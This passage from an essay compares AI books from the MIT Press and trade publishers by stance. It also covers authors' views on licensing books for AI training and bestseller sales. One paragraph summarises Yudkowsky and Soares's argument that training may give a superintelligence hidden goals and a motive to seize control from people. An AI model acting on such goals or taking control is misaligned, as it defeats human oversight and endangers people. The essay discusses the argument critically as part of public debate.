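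Two books from 2024 are also free to read online. In *The Line*, the legal scholar James Boyle asks when an AI system might have a claim to be treated as a person, and how the law would decide. He compares the question with disputes over animals and over corporations, which already have some of the legal rights of people. In *Moral Codes*, the computer scientist Alan Blackwell argues that the world needs less AI and better programming languages, so that ordinary people can control computers themselves. Like Littman, Blackwell is interested in who gets to program, but he is much more critical of AI as the way to widen access.

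None of the titles in these lists indicates an argument about catastrophic risk, though *Robophilosophy* or another edited volume may include a chapter on it. Of the open books on AI, Leben's has the clearest argument about harm, and the danger it describes comes from institutions that use imperfect systems to make decisions about people.

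## How the press's AI books compare with those of trade publishers

General readers have to buy most of the MIT Press's AI books, just as they buy those of trade publishers. Catastrophic-risk arguments are nearly absent from the press's free work, so one might expect its paid books to focus more on present harms and doubts about AI's abilities, and trade publishers' books to focus more on catastrophe.

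The table sorts 13 books from 2024 to 2026 into the same five classes as the free work. They are prominent titles with varied positions, not a random sample. Of the three trade titles from 2026, Sebastian Mallaby's won the Financial Times' business book award, according to Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*, and Kevin Roose's is in the top ten of Publishers Weekly's *Best Books 2026* (2026). The third, by Richard Socher, adds an optimistic view.

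| Book | Publisher and year | Main claim | Main class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, *Taming Silicon Valley* | MIT Press, 2024 | Current AI is unreliable and dangerous, and the public must press governments to regulate it | Present harm |
| Julian Togelius, *Artificial General Intelligence* | MIT Press, 2024 | General intelligence has several meanings, and there is more than one technical route to it | Explanation |
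| De Kai, *Raising AI* | MIT Press, 2025 | AI systems learn from how people behave, so people should bring them up like children | Present harm |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, *What Is Intelligence?* | MIT Press, 2025 | Intelligence is essentially prediction, and AI continues a process that began with life | Explanation |
| Stephan Raaijmakers, *Large Language Models* | MIT Press, 2025 | How language models learn from data explains both their abilities and their limits | Explanation |
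| Mark Coeckelbergh, *Artificial Religion* | MIT Press, 2026 | Western religion and human longings shape how people think about AI | Explanation |
| Yuval Noah Harari, *Nexus* | Random House, 2024 | AI can make decisions by itself, so people could lose control of the information networks they depend on | Catastrophic risk |
| Karen Hao, *Empire of AI* | Penguin Press, 2025 | AI companies take labour, data and resources much as colonial empires did | Present harm |
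| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *The AI Con* | Harper, 2025 | Hype about AI hides how little it understands and helps companies exploit people | Capability scepticism |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Little, Brown, 2025 | Superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone | Catastrophic risk |
| Sebastian Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | Penguin Press, 2026 | Demis Hassabis's career shows how science and commerce together drove the search for superintelligence | Explanation |
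| Kevin Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | Farrar, Straus and Giroux, 2026 | What happened inside a few companies explains how the race to superintelligence came about | Explanation |
| Richard Socher, *The Eureka Machine* | PublicAffairs, 2026 | AI can begin a new era of scientific discovery | Case for benefits |

### The MIT Press authors

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, starts from the unreliability of language models. Publishers Weekly's review of *Taming Silicon Valley* gives one of his examples, in which ChatGPT wrote that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers. Marcus takes such mistakes as evidence that a system built to predict words doesn't understand them. Models have since settled open problems in mathematics, so the example is now poor evidence about what AI can do.

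Marcus's political argument depends less on it, because a capable product can do even more harm than an unreliable one. He makes eight policy suggestions, ranging from data rights to layers of oversight and tax reform, according to UNT Libraries' record of *Taming Silicon Valley*. Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, objected that such rules would end up "further disenfranchising the masses".

Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same fact about prediction. He begins with the origin of life and describes an experiment with random strings of computer code. The computer joins two strings, runs the result as a program that may rewrite itself, and then splits it in two again. After many rounds, programs that copy themselves appear, although nobody wrote one. Agüera y Arcas thinks life began in a similar way, and that organisms became more intelligent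 as they cooperated and had to predict their surroundings and each other. On this view, a model trained to predict text may really be intelligent. But the experiment doesn't establish that prediction is enough for understanding, which is the claim Marcus disputes.

Togelius and Raaijmakers both wrote for the Essential Knowledge series, the press's short introductions for nonspecialists. Togelius, a computer scientist, compares large models trained on existing data with agents that learn in open-ended virtual worlds as routes to more general AI. He also asks whether general AI would endanger humanity, so the press's recent list does cover that subject. Raaijmakers explains how language models work and how governments might regulate them. According to the publisher's description at Penguin Random House, he "defangs the more sensational arguments".

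De Kai and Coeckelbergh are both interested in what people bring to AI. De Kai thinks systems that recommend videos and posts both imitate and influence their users. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, traces ideas about machines to Western religious stories and connects them with political power.

### The trade authors

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their argument starts from how engineers make modern AI, which MIRI (2025) summarises as "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust a model's parameters until it performs well, but don't write its goals directly. Training may therefore produce goals that lead to good results during training but very different results once the system has more power. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a superintelligence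 would have both reason and ability to take control from people. They call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, according to Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Much depends on whether developers could learn from their mistakes. Even if training gives imperfect control, the problems might show up in weaker systems, where people can still fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a method tested on a system too weak to take over may fail on the first one that can, and that nobody would get a second attempt. That is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't justify the near certainty in their title, since incomplete evidence from weaker systems could still be useful.

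*Nexus*, by the historian Harari, covers information networks "from stone tablets to algorithms", as the blog divbyzero puts it. Printing presses and radios only spread what people had decided to say, whereas AI can choose and create messages itself. Harari fears both that dictators will use this ability and that nobody will control it, so the book could also be classed under present harm.

Hao's book of investigative journalism about OpenAI connects the company's internal conflicts with the low-paid workers who label its data and the communities that supply water and land for data centres. Bender and Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist, argue that predictions of doom and promises of abundance are two versions of the same hype, because both exaggerate what the technology can do. AI's improvement has weakened their argument about capability but not their argument about labour, since a company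 can replace or underpay people with a capable system as well as a poor one.

### Whether the lists lean

The guess about trade publishers fits their books poorly. Only two of the seven are mainly about catastrophe, and present harm, capability scepticism and the case for benefits have one each. Four of the MIT Press's six books are mainly explanatory. The other two are about present harm or capability scepticism, about the same share as the trade publishers' two of seven.

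The remaining difference is that none of the MIT Press books is mainly a warning of catastrophe. With so few books, this could easily be chance. If the publisher made no difference, two warnings among the 13 books would both come from trade houses 27 percent of the time (7/13 × 6/12). If *Nexus* is counted as a book about present harm instead, only one warning is left, and it would come from a trade house more than half the time.

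MIT Press' complete *Spring 2026 catalog* is a useful check on a hand-picked list. Its trade and academic trade sections include four new books mainly about AI. *Auditing AI*, by a group of eleven specialists, covers harms such as false arrests after facial recognition errors. In *How Deeply Human Is Language?*, whose subtitle mentions "the AI Fantasy", the neurolinguist Yosef Grodzinsky tests language models against linguistic theory and evidence from the brain. The other two are Coeckelbergh's book and a history of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. Half of the season's AI books are therefore about present harm or scepticism about AI's capabilities, and again none is about catastrophe.

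The shortlist for the Financial Times' 2026 Business Book of the Year is a rough equivalent for trade publishing. Three of its six books were about the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Sainsbury Library's *The Financial Times’ Business Book of the Year 2026!* (2026), and The Publishing Post's *The Financial Times Business Book of the Year 2026 Shortlist* (2026) mentions AI weapons among the subjects. The winner was Mallaby's biography. However, the judges want insight into business, which favours stories about companies over arguments about extinction.

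Many books outside the sample are counterexamples. Barnes & Noble lists *The AI Con* alongside two trade books, Joy Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI*, about bias, and a sceptical guide by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Pan Macmillan publishes Madhumita Murgia's *Code Dependent*, on how AI already affects people's lives. Trade houses also sell practical guides. Kirkus Reviews (2025) reported that Christopher Mims concludes in his January 2026 book from Crown Currency that AI is a tool and an assistant.

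Academic publishers have also published books on catastrophic risk. Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, probably the best-known book on the subject before Yudkowsky and Soares's. The MIT Press published Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* a year later and was still selling it in 2026. Shanahan, a professor of robotics, considers how engineers might build human-level AI, how it might improve itself further, and why its goals could endanger people. He examines scenarios without predicting which will happen. Taylor & Francis published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which is on a list of key books in the Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*.

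### One author, both kinds of publisher

Marcus has published with both the MIT Press and trade publishers, so his books allow a comparison with the same author. In 2001 the MIT Press published *The Algebraic Mind*, his book about the neural networks of the time. In one example, Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. Given an odd number, it still produced a 0 at the end. A person would infer the rule "copy the input", but the network had learned each digit separately and had never seen a 1 in the last position.

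In 2019 Marcus and Ernest Davis made a related argument for general readers in *Rebooting AI*, published by Pantheon, a trade house. They argued that deep learning lacked common sense and that engineers should combine it with explicit knowledge and reasoning. Five years later, Marcus returned to the MIT Press with *Taming Silicon Valley*. The Kirkus review of that book quotes the verdict that current AI is "a mess, seductive but unreliable", a description that would also have fitted *Rebooting AI*.

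Marcus's scepticism therefore doesn't come from the publisher. If anything, the more recent MIT Press book devotes more space to danger, and the description on the bookshop City Lights' site includes "even our extinction" among the possible outcomes. But ChatGPT came out between the two books, and Marcus became much more involved in politics, so the change probably had little to do with the move to MIT Press. The comparison also covers only one author, whose views were well established before either book, so it can't show what the press does with authors it knows less well.

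### Explanations other than editorial preference

The most obvious explanation for any difference is who writes the books. Five of the six MIT Press authors in the table have held university posts, and academics are often more comfortable explaining a dispute than predicting its outcome. Hao, Mallaby and Roose are journalists, and Yudkowsky and Soares work outside universities. But several academics also publish with trade houses. Bender and Harari are professors, and Geoffrey Hinton, a university researcher for most of his career, chose Penguin Random House for *Smarter Than Us*, a forthcoming book on how machines may soon surpass people.

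University presses also send manuscripts to outside specialists before accepting them. Reviewers could well object to a title as certain as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and ask for fuller treatment of opposing views. Peer review may affect how confidently authors write, but Bostrom's and Shanahan's books suggest that it doesn't stop university presses from publishing on the subject.

Slow publishing schedules explain even less. They matter for a book about the latest model, but the argument that superintelligence could escape control is much older than ChatGPT. A press that needed two or three years to produce a book could have published several on it by now.

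Money is probably more important. A trade publisher that expects wide sales can offer a large advance on future royalties. Literary agents usually take a percentage, so they have a reason to offer trade publishers their most saleable authors first. A book with a dramatic warning or inside access to a famous company may therefore go to a trade publisher before an editor at the MIT Press sees it. The press does pay advances, since a respondent to its author survey mentioned one, but it can rarely expect the same sales.

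Agents also take on books about subjects other than AI catastrophe. Agence Eliane Benisti has a page offering *The Time of AI*, the next book by Kate Crawford, who criticizes the industry's present harms and published her last book with Yale University Press. On the website of The Nerd Reich, Gil Duran credited an agent with taking his 2026 book on the politics of Silicon Valley seriously "when no other agent would return my queries".

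The series format matters too. Essential Knowledge books are short expert overviews, so an author who wanted to campaign for a halt to AI would be a poor fit. This explains the books by Togelius and Raaijmakers fairly well, but not the rest of the list. Outsiders can't separate the press's preferences from what authors and agents offer it, because the proposals it rejected aren't public.

### What the press has said, and what it stands to gain

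The press doesn't seem to have published any criteria for choosing AI books. In the spring 2026 catalogue, its director, Amy Brand, wrote that the season's books "confront the urgent questions of our time" and highlighted six new ones. None of the six is about AI, which is some evidence that the press wasn't running a campaign on the subject.

Brand has written much more about AI companies' use of books. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books* reproduced an email in which the press told authors that several AI companies and data brokers had offered to pay for training material. The press said it had made no deal "thus far" but believed companies were already using its books.

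The email was part of a survey of about 6,000 authors in late 2024. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI?* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from the more than 850 who replied, roughly one in seven. Half were open to licensing or supported it under conditions such as payment and attribution, and about 10 percent were undecided. Only 3 percent supported use without consent, payment or attribution, and another 3 percent would accept use with attribution alone. The remaining third or so were presumably opposed. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the proportions might not hold for all the press's authors.

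The respondents also disagreed about whether an open-access licence permits training, a question that applies to D2O books. One wrote that open access "should not mean Open to Theft of ideas or Credit".

In *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a white paper for MIT, Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) wrote that income from licensing could help the institute's publishers, including the press, when budgets are tight. They also warned that authors' conflicting wishes could paralyse decisions. They gave an example from Cambridge University Press. If a $5 million deal covered 141,000 titles and 20 percent went to authors, the authors' share would be about $7 per title, and the publisher would keep $4 million.

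This interest could influence the press in either direction. Anger about unlicensed training might make it more sympathetic to books about corporate power, while the hope of a deal might make it more careful about offending AI companies. Brand and colleagues expressed both attitudes when they described "extraordinary potential and profound threat". There is no evidence that either attitude has affected which books the press accepts. Trade publishers have similar interests, and 404 Media noted that several major publishers were already selling their authors' work for training.

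### Sales and bestseller lists

Reliable sales figures for individual AI books are scarce. Circana BookScan counts print sales at many American shops but sells the detailed data to subscribers. Neither the six MIT Press books nor *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a public sales total that would allow a comparison.

Bestseller lists are the next best evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached seventh place on the New York Times' combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there asked what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. A ranking only shows how a book sold relative to others that week. MIRI reported that millions of people had viewed interviews and appearances by the authors. These may have spread the argument further than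 the book did, but view counts don't measure readership.

Duran's *The Nerd Reich* entered the hardcover list at number three, so attacks on the industry's power can sell at least as well as warnings of extinction. Mallaby's biography was also a New York Times best seller, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*. None of the six MIT Press books seems to have made the list, though several received other recognition. *Raising AI*, for instance, was on J.P. Morgan's summer reading list.

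Publicity, famous authors and the size of the first printing are probably more important reasons than poor distribution. Penguin Random House lists Raaijmakers's book on its American site, and Penguin Australia lists *Taming Silicon Valley* with the MIT Press as the imprint, so some of the press's books appear in the same online catalogues as those of its much larger competitors.

Even the successful trade books reached a small part of the market. Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose Slightly in 2025* gives a BookScan total of 762.4 million print copies for the year. Books+Publishing (2026) reported that Kamala Harris's campaign memoir was the only new title among the year's ten bestselling nonfiction books in print, so neither Hao's book nor Yudkowsky and Soares's made the list. None of this can be compared with the average of 2,000 to 3,000 downloads for a D2O book, because a bestseller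 ranking doesn't show how many copies a book sold.
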